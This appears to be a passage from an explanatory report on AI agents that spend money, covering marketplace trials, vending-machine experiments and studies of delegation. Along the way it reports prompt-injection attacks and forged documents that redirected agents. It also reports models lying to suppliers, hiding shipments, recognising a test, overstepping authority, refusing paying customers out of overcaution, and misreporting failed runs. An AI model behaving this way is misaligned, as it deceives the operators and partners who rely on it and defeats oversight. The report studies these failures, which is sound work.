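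The agent usually cannot check such claims, but they may be useful if true, and a sensible person might also pay more for a popular product. One of the strong cues was a change of wording that added no information. The models paid more for a product when its description gave the share of buyers who kept it rather than the share who returned it. Most of the 113,472 trials used older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact premiums may not apply to current agents.

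Some sellers may hide instructions in their product pages, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives both the page and its operator's instructions as text, so it may follow commands in the page as if they came from the operator. In Magentic Marketplace, this attack often redirected all payments to the dishonest seller when the buyers ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted prompt injection, fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injections.

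This suggests that better models help a good deal. But the researchers used fixed texts, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a page until one version works, so an operator still needs a spending limit in the payment software.

### Paying, and putting a wrong order right

Before it pays, the agent has to decide whether it has enough information to buy. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a check in which a second, cheaper model reads the shopper's concern and the product information, but not the instruction to complete the purchase. If this model judges the information insufficient, the main agent can do no more than ask for confirmation. If the trolley's listing didn't mention stairs, for example, the agent would ask the treasurer.

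Most shoppers seem to want an agent to ask before it pays. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days of 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in total, about 2,000 times as much.

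An agent can also accidentally pay twice for the same order. If the shop's site freezes after the agent presses "buy", the agent may not know whether the order went through. If it tries again, the association may end up with two trolleys. A good ordering interface prevents this by having the buyer attach a unique code, called an idempotency key, to each order. If a second request arrives with the same code, the shop's software treats it as a repeat and doesn't charge again. On an ordinary web page, the agent has to check its order history or email before trying again.

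Agents are fairly good at the paperwork that follows a purchase. In Fan and colleagues' simulated market, the ten models averaged 90 per cent on tasks about an order's lifecycle but only 40 per cent on tasks about timing. The simulated sellers followed fixed rules, whereas a real seller may ignore an email or blame the buyer for damaged goods.

The agent also has to find out that something is wrong. A tracking page can show that the trolley was delivered, but not that it has only one wheel. Even in simulation, where every event leaves a record, 99 of the 861 imperfect runs ended with the same final records as a fully correct run of the same task, so someone who checked only the outcome could have missed the errors. To check the trolley, the agent needs the treasurer to open the box and send a photograph. It can then request a refund and order a return label, but it needs a person to take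 the parcel to the post office.

### Services that replace a worker

An agent that needs physical work done can often buy the service from a company that already employs people to do it, instead of hiring someone itself.

| Work | Service | What the agent supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a parcel | Courier | Two addresses, size, weight and collection time | Nobody is there to hand over the parcel |
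| Storing, packing and posting goods | Fulfilment warehouse | A stock list and each customer's order | Stock arrives damaged or with the wrong label |
| Making posters or books | Online printer | A file, paper size, quantity and address | The file contains a mistake, which the printer copies faithfully |
| Setting up and running computers | Cloud computing | The type of machine and how long to run it | The agent forgets to switch it off, and the bill grows |

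People still do much of this work, but the company recruits them, trains them and finds cover when somebody is ill, so the agent never needs to know who they are. An agent can run much of a small online shop this way. It sends goods from the manufacturer to a fulfilment warehouse, which packs and posts each order when the shop's software forwards it.

Cloud computing suits agents best because an agent can use a rented machine within minutes and test it without a person's help. When an agent orders posters, it can check the print file but needs someone to look at the printed copies.

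A standard service with an ordering interface is easier for an agent than a custom job because the seller has already made most of the decisions. A print shop that sells posters, for example, offers a few sizes and papers, shows the price before payment, and rejects an impossible order with an error message that the agent can read. If the posters are good, the agent can repeat the order next month. The agent mostly has to fill in a valid order, which the models in Agentic Commerce World did well.

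Buying a bookcase to fit an uneven alcove requires much more. Somebody has to measure the wall, the carpenter has to interpret the request and quote a price, and the buyer and carpenter may disagree about whether the result is good enough. The agent has to settle all this in conversation, often about things it cannot see.

Standard services also do only what their terms cover. A courier would collect 30 sealed and labelled boxes of books from the house-clearance firm, but would not sort and pack a thousand loose ones, so the book sale needed a worker with a van.

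### Sellers and platforms that refuse agents

The best-known dispute over a shop's refusal to serve agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. In March 2026, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tool from Amazon's site, but an appeals court overturned the order in August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

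Amazon argued that Perplexity's tool "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking laws. The appeals court thought this claim would probably fail (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

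Perplexity's agent may therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now. The ruling dealt only with the temporary ban, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted in August that the lawsuit was still going on. Lifting the ban also did not oblige Amazon to make its site work for agents.

Later that September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and describes a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon has a commercial interest in this fight because it sells advertising to the sellers on its site, and an agent that penalises "Sponsored" labels makes those adverts less valuable. By late November, Amazon and Meta were in talks about Muse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sees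 the talks as a negotiation over who gets paid.

On 24 November 2026, Google announced that from 1 February 2027 AI agents must reach Gmail, Drive, Calendar and the rest of Google Workspace through its own servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Faisal (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail*, adds that agents may also use Google's command-line tool, but that any still using the ordinary programming interfaces will get only the lowest usage allowance. Large users will start paying for requests in April. Parekh gives the price as $0.10 to $0.50 per thousand.

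The fee matters less to a small operator than the limits on sending email. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Gmail server lets an agent search and read messages and write drafts, but Google reserves the tools for sending them for approved partners. *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026) reports that Google's system also requires a person to confirm before an email is sent or a file's sharing settings change.

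Requiring a person to check and send each message might have stopped Cass from writing to a member of Parliament in Hannah Fry's name. But it would also cause delays. If an agent drafted enquiries to four table-hire firms at midnight, they would not go out until someone got up and sent them.

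## Carrying a plan through weeks of steps

The book sale would take an agent six weeks and perhaps a hundred steps, starting with an email to a hall and ending with the last payment to the sellers. An agent can be good at every step and still be more likely than not to fail at the whole job.

### The arithmetic of a long plan

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps don't affect each other, and a single failure ruins the plan. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability

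P = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this comes to 0.366, so an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would still fail to complete the sale nearly two times in three. To complete it 90 per cent of the time, the agent could make only about one error in a thousand steps.

Checking makes a great difference. If the agent notices a share d of its errors and tries each of those steps once more, a step ends well with probability

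q = p + (1 − p) × d × p

If d = 0.9, then q = 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891, and all hundred steps succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Programming suits agents partly because a failed attempt wastes very little.

The formula overestimates the chance of success for an agent that spends money, because it treats every step as one that can be retried. An agent that has printed 500 posters with the wrong date has to pay again to replace them, and a driver who has gone to the wrong address must still be paid. If ten of the hundred steps are irreversible, so that noticing an error in them doesn't save the plan, the chance of success drops from 90 to 82 per cent.

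The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Often it isn't, because whatever caused the error is still there. An agent that wrote the wrong closing time for the hall in its notes will read the same wrong time when it tries again.

| Assumptions about the 100 steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| The agent never checks its work | 37% |
| It notices 90% of errors and retries once | 90% |
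| The same, but it cannot undo 10 of the steps | 82% |
| The same, but it cannot undo 30 of the steps | 69% |
| It can undo every step, but a retry works only half the time | 58% |

Errors with a common cause also come in clusters. An agent might make no mistakes in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth write down something false at the start and then get one step in ten wrong. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent, and it completes the plan about 90 per cent of the time without any checking, much better than the 37 per cent for independent errors. But the bad run contains about ten errors, and the agent may pay for each of them. The operator should worry less about the average error rate than about how much the worst run could cost, which is a good reason for a spending cap that doesn't depend on the agent.

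These formulas describe an event better than a business. A book sale can't happen without a hall, but a shop that overpays for crisps loses a few dollars and opens again the next day. The danger for a business is that mistakes accumulate, or that one sends the agent permanently off course.

### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs' founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), designed *Vending-Bench* to test this danger. Language models run a simulated vending machine, where they must count stock, place orders, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more text than a model can take in at once.

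The best models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed. Typically, the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived on the promised date, couldn't find the goods in storage, and decided that something was badly wrong instead of waiting a day. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

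Vending-Bench 2 is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The run ends early if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after the agent has agreed to buy, reliable suppliers go bankrupt, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so if any wrong message ended the run, an agent that got 99 per cent of them right would almost never finish the year.

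Current models do reach it. According to Andon Labs, the most successful ones use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. The table combines the September 2026 results, including those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with two November scores from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

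| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

All of these agents multiplied their starting money by at least 18, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best score. No person has played through the simulated year to confirm that estimate. Still, the leading agents no longer lose track of their plans, so their remaining weakness seems to be in business judgement.

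Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. 新智元, relaying a post by Andon Labs, reports that Fable recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy or a customer's complaint as a possible trap. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result, but it still affects how far anyone can trust these scores.

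The same model made nearly all the sales in Andon Labs' December trial, where the businesses had to find their own buyers. A model's rank in one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rank in the other.

The simulation also leaves out most of the physical and legal work. When a delivery arrives, the software adds it to the agent's stock list, so nobody has to open the box or photograph its contents. The agent moves goods into the machine with a tool call. Customers' purchases depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week, and customers cannot talk the agent into a discount.

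The score also doesn't measure conduct. All three models that Andon Labs tested in late September lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, which turned one bad decision into a rule for the rest of the run. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed deliberate invention. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still beat all three, so a high score doesn't require lying. But a real operator could lose a supplier or face a lawsuit over behaviour that doesn't reduce the final bank balance in the test.

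### Project Vend

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers on Slack. It kept notes because the full history of the shop was too long for the model to read.

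Andon Labs' staff did all the physical work. Claudius could ask them by email to restock or inspect the shop, for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, although Claudius did not know this. Claudius's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. Phase one therefore tested the agent's decisions much more than its ability to trade with real companies.

Claudius found suppliers quickly, including two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful goods. But it was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

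The shop lost money over the month. Its steepest loss came after Claudius bought a batch of tungsten cubes in response to a joke and then sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius could have raised its crisp prices at any time, but once it owned the cubes, it could only choose how much to lose on them.

It also failed to stick to its own decisions. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

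Claudius's memory was also unreliable. On 31 March, it described a conversation with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after its notes described a fictional meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not explain why the episode began or ended.

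Phase two, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, changed so much at once that nobody can assign the improvement to one cause.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Places | One shop in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one each in New York and London |
| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a manager called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius |
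| Tools | Web search, notes, Slack, price changes | Also a customer database, a stock list with purchase costs, a web browser, payment links and reminders |
| Finances | A loss | Hardly any loss-making weeks by the end |
| Buying | Andon Labs played the wholesaler | Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase |

One of the most effective changes was Anthropic's instruction that Claudius look up an item's cost and delivery time before replying to a customer. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery dates as soon as a customer asked for something. Under the new procedure, prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were realistic. The payment links also helped, because they let Claudius collect a customer's money before it ordered anything.

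The manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which cost the shop just as much. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of the manager.

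Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model and so having the same blind spots. An engineer asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. Neither agent saw a problem, and Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds before a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. In the formula, a second agent raises the share of errors noticed only if it would not have made the same errors itself. Clothius, which had a separate job and its own tools, was more successful, and many of its products made a profit.

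People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations. Claudius, for example, offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that its staff might also help with ordering, for a fee. The machines' profits are therefore evidence about agents working with human help. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes the experiment's expansion into a shop, a café and radio stations, and proposes turning their operating histories into repeatable tests.

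### The newsroom machine

Anthropic's employees tired of tricking Claudius, so the company installed a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and let reporters test the setups from both phases. The reporters found many ways to get things for free. One told the first version that charging for goods broke a company rule, and it cut every price to zero. Reporters also convinced the agent that buying a PlayStation 5 would be good marketing, and it bought the console and gave it away.

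The second version added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to keep order. A reporter then forged papers from a board meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the manager's powers and halted all profit-making. Both agents accepted the papers and went back to giving the goods away.

The reporters were trying to make the machine fail and had hours to do it, so its losses don't predict what would happen in an ordinary office. Their success does show that an agent's judgment offers little protection against a patient person with a false document. A dishonest supplier in Vending-Bench 2 can cheat the agent on one order, but the newsroom customer changed what the agent believed about its own rules, so every later sale went wrong. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stayed in force, as a card limit does, because the software doesn't read the documents.

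### Open goals in AI Village

AI Village gave its agents vaguer goals than selling snacks. In spring 2025, four of them raised about $2,000 for charity in about a month. Donors paid through an ordinary fundraising page, so the agents never had to hold or spend the money. Spectators could advise or distract the agents in a public chat.

The story event that followed is a better example of a long plan, because everything else depended on finding a venue. The agents did well at the parts they could retry, such as the slides and the website. But they tended to believe o3's false claims about the venue, so they checked one another no more independently than Claudius and its manager did.

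The organisers' instruction to use a park helped more than the hours of human work suggest, because a person who takes over the one step that was going to fail turns a failed plan into a successful one. Without human help, early-2025 models would probably almost never complete such a plan.

### What goes wrong when people delegate

The trials so far involve a few dozen agents, most of them in unusual circumstances. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They found 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

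The study covers how agents behave, not failures caused by a lack of ability. It would exclude an agent that misjudges the demand for novelty mugs but include one that orders the mugs after its operator has said no. The trials of agents with money include an example of every group.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example from an agent with money |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% | Muse slept for over 40 hours of a 72-hour business trial |
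| Ignoring instructions or departing from the plan | 26.8% | Claudius abolished discount codes, then brought them back |
| Misreporting what it did, or the tools, facts and sources it had | 17.3% | o3 invented a budget and contacts for a venue search |
| Overstepping its authority, or asking when it should proceed | 15.7% | Claudius tried to hire a security guard |
| Flattery, overconfidence or giving in too easily | 6.8% | Claudius gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them |
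| Exposing private information | 2.5% | Cass published its passwords |
| Meeting the measure but missing the purpose | 1.9% | Qwen 3.8, told to make money, billed strangers for work it had not done |

Bottleneck Labs found that almost every agent in its seven-model trial, like Muse, chose to sleep for most of the three days. Sleeping costs little but wastes the time available before a deadline, while an agent that retries a blocked checkout all night can run up a large bill. In the Reddit posts, complaints about wasted time and resources grew over the 18 months, while complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of the total. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as agents got better at following instructions, people gave them longer jobs, which can waste more time and resources.

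Too much caution can also be a failure. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs' December trial, GPT-6.2 Astra refused people who were ready to pay because it applied the 24-hour limit on deliveries too strictly. One of them was an actor who wanted to play Santa and was available in time. Gemini 4 Neon needed less help than the other two models, but twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms. Neither model made the other's mistake, so an operator who tells an agent to "ask less" may well get more false birth dates.

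The percentages describe complaints on Reddit by people who were mostly programmers, not how often each failure occurs. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users, the failures these users had met most often did not match the most common complaints. Fifteen of the 17 people asked about agents that give in too easily had experienced it, compared with one of the 14 asked about leaked information. Users' memories were also a poor guide, since only about half could recall a specific failure before they saw the descriptions.

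The study's most worrying result for anyone who funds an agent is that users expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. The failures that users thought both serious and hard to spot included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. These are opinions, and people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. But if the opinions are roughly right, an agent or operator who catches 90 per cent of errors is mostly catching the less serious ones, and the 90 per cent success rate in the formula is too optimistic even for a plan in which every step can be repeated.

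The users most often proposed rewriting the agent's instructions to prevent a repeat. Those who had experienced a failure themselves were more inclined than the others to rely on instructions and manual checks, and less inclined to restrict the agent's permissions. One programmer no longer trusted the agent's summaries and read the code changes before accepting them. The treasurer of the residents' association could do much the same by comparing the bank statement with the agent's list of purchases each week. She would find the second trolley that way, but she would have to read the agent's emails to find a promise it had made to a carpenter.

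## Which steps still need a person, and why

Even an agent that never made a mistake would need people for the book sale, because it could not carry the books or sign for the hall. Steps need a person for five main reasons, and spending money helps with some of them much more than others.

| Why the step needs a person | Does money alone close the gap? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no body at the place | Usually, if somebody nearby wants the work | Robots |
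| The agent has no legal identity | No, because a legal person has to take on the duty | Changed law |
| The law requires a licensed professional | Yes, at the professional's price each time | Changed rules |
| The other party will deal only with a person | Sometimes | A change of policy by that party |
| The agent lacks the judgement | Only if it can tell good work from bad | Better models |

### Presence, signatures and refusals

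Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, had to pay Andon Labs' staff to stock the shelves. Paying was enough because the work was simple and Andon Labs already had people who could reach the shop. An agent that needs someone in a remote village tonight may not find anyone at a reasonable price.

Robots would remove the need for a person in one kind of physical work at a time. An agent can already buy a taxi ride, and machines are starting to do the driving. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reports Uber's warning that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run". An agent would order the ride in much the same way with or without a driver. But a robotaxi can't carry a box of books upstairs, so delivering one to a third-floor flat would still need a person.

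Mona's budget could pay the rent on the Stockholm café, but Andon Labs had to sign the lease. An agent could in principle pay a stranger to sign, but the stranger would then owe the rent for the whole term and would want far more money than for running an errand. A better model would still need someone to sign. In practice this often matters little, because a company signs a lease once and can then leave the agent to run the business for years.

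Some companies, including United Airlines and Amazon, refuse to deal with agents, even those buying for a paying customer. If an airline objects only to software using its site, the agent's operator can book the ticket herself, or the agent can pay a travel agent to do it. A landlord who insists on meeting the person in charge is harder to satisfy, because the agent can't hire someone to stand in for that person. Companies can add or drop such restrictions quickly. United's block was a business decision, and the airline could reverse it without any advance in AI.

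### The Delegation Divide

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, estimated how much of the world's work agents could take over. They took 18,796 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and had two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate each task on a four-level scale:

- **Level 0:** an agent has no meaningful role.
- **Level 1:** a person does the task, with help from AI along the way.
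- **Level 2:** an agent does substantial parts alone, but a person must do an essential step or check the work.
- **Level 3:** an agent does the whole task, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The models had to assume the agents publicly available in October 2026, with no robots. When the two models disagreed, the researchers used the lower level. They then calculated an index for each occupation:

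index = Σ wₜ × [levelₜ ≥ 2]

The bracket equals 1 if task t is at level 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The weight wₜ depends on how important the task is and how often workers do it, and the weights in each occupation add up to 1. If the tasks at levels 2 and 3 carry 0.6 of the weight, the index is 60 per cent.

| Occupational group | Index | Most common barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | Access |
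| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | Access |
| Professionals | 69.9% | Access |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 64.4% | Access |
| Service and sales workers | 39.6% | Physical |
| Plant and machine operators | 18.4% | Physical |
| Skilled agricultural workers | 17.4% | Physical |
| Craft and related trades workers | 17.4% | Physical |
| Elementary occupations, such as labouring | 12.3% | Physical |

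Very little of the managers' work reached level 3, because the models left the decisions to a person, so the managers' 81.8 per cent does not mean that an agent could replace four managers in five. Across 146 countries, the researchers put 35.2 per cent of working time at level 2 or above and only 2.5 per cent at level 3.

The models also recorded the barriers to fully delegating each task. They marked a physical barrier on 94.1 per cent of the task weight in elementary occupations. In office work, the most common barrier was the need for access to systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. An operator can solve some of these access problems by giving the agent a login. The models marked accountability (laws, licences and liability) as a barrier on 44.8 per cent of professionals' task weight, and the need for personal trust on 51.6 per cent of managers'.

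All these figures are language models' judgements, and no agent was given the tasks to test them. The results varied widely with the choice of model. The worldwide index was 35.3 per cent using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4 per cent using Haiku's. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, the share that Sonnet placed at level 2 or above rose from 37.6 to 56.8 per cent with a standard prompt that describes the model as a coding agent.

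A group of people led by one of the two researchers also rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers, and chose the same level as the models 71 per cent of the time. The group put 50 tasks at level 3, but the models had put 42 of those at level 2. People and models therefore disagreed mainly about whether somebody still has to check the agent's work.

The ranking of occupations is more reliable than the percentages. It has a correlation of 0.93 with an earlier measure of which jobs language models can speed up. But none of the four barriers covers poor judgement, so the index relies on models to identify the tasks they do badly.

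### Digital work that agents still get wrong

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* instead tests finished work, using 240 projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The projects involve no physical labour or contact with clients, so lacking a body can't be the reason an agent fails.

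The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the index appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results as 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Newer models exist, so the best score today may well be higher. But the agents had generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

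An agent could buy this work, since people had already sold it on Upwork. But the agent would then have to judge what it received, and agents are poor at that too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent, so people had rejected at least 65 per cent of the work the judge accepted.

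Checking finished work can be difficult. For a client who wanted a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. To notice the model's flaws, a judge has to open it in the right program and look at its geometry. An agent that can't do this could pay a freelancer for an equally bad model presented with a good picture.

Failed attempts are also expensive. The spending cap for Fable 5 was $150 per project, and 15.8% of attempts were acceptable. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The actual computing cost is lower because most attempts finished below the cap, but it doesn't include paying a person to find the acceptable projects.

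An operator can't use a job's length alone to decide whether it needs a person. In the Delegation Divide, the models rated tasks of about twelve minutes as the most likely to be fully delegable. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that take people hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

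Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which gave six models 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles. Each model's score was the share of the requirements for an employee's work that it met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 per cent each, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

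*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Epoch's own staff set the standard, and a handful of tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general.

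In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent that hires an expert only when it knows it is stuck would not have hired one here.

As models improve, fewer steps need a person. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

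### Utah's prescription pilot

Licensing rules can require a person even when an agent's judgement is good enough. The agent or its operator can then pay a doctor, an electrician or an architect. In Utah, the health company Doctronic charges $39 for a video consultation with a doctor and $4 for a prescription renewal by AI, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

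To allow the cheaper option, AI prescription renewals, Utah had to make exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, who may practise medicine and remote prescribing (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the programme the first state-approved one in the country to let AI take part legally in renewal decisions. The AI may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription.

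The pilot reduces the doctor's role in three stages:

| Stage | Renewals covered | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a sample of about 10 per cent |

Healthesystems gives the number of patients in the first two stages, and Fortune (2026) gives the size of the later sample. Fortune describes the first 250 as renewals in each category of medicine, not as patients, which would mean many more early reviews.

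Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the AI prescribing pilot, which was still in its first stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state replied that a doctor was still reviewing every recommendation.

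Results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which cautions that the sample was small. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

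Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about six renewals that a doctor disagreed with. The doctor may have been cautious about some renewals that were safe. But if the rate stayed the same in the third and last stage, most of the six would reach a pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The other 28 requests would still need a doctor.

The pilot also keeps a person legally accountable. Drug Topics (2026) reports that renewed prescriptions carry the name of a Doctronic physician. As of the May results, the pilot was still in its first stage, so a doctor's time limited how many renewals it could issue.

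### How human steps set the pace

The steps that need people can account for most of a plan's time and cost, even when there are few of them. Suppose a gallery owner asks an agent to put on a small exhibition in a rented room. The agent's own work takes six hours and $20 of computing. The owner takes a day to sign the lease. A licensed electrician charges $180 and takes three days to come and inspect the wiring, and a worker charges $100 and takes a day to hang the pictures. If each step waits for the one before, the exhibition is ready after 126 hours and costs $300 plus rent.

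| Change | Time | Cost before rent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126 hours | $300 |
| The agent works ten times as fast | 121 hours | $300 |
| The agent books the electrician and the worker for the same period | 102 hours | $300 |
| The electrician comes within a day for an extra $90 | 78 hours | $390 |
| The agent does both of these | 54 hours | $390 |

People account for 95 per cent of the time and 93 per cent of the cost, so a much faster model hardly helps. The agent can save a day at no extra cost by working out early which people it needs and booking them together. It can save more time by paying a rush fee, if an electrician is available.

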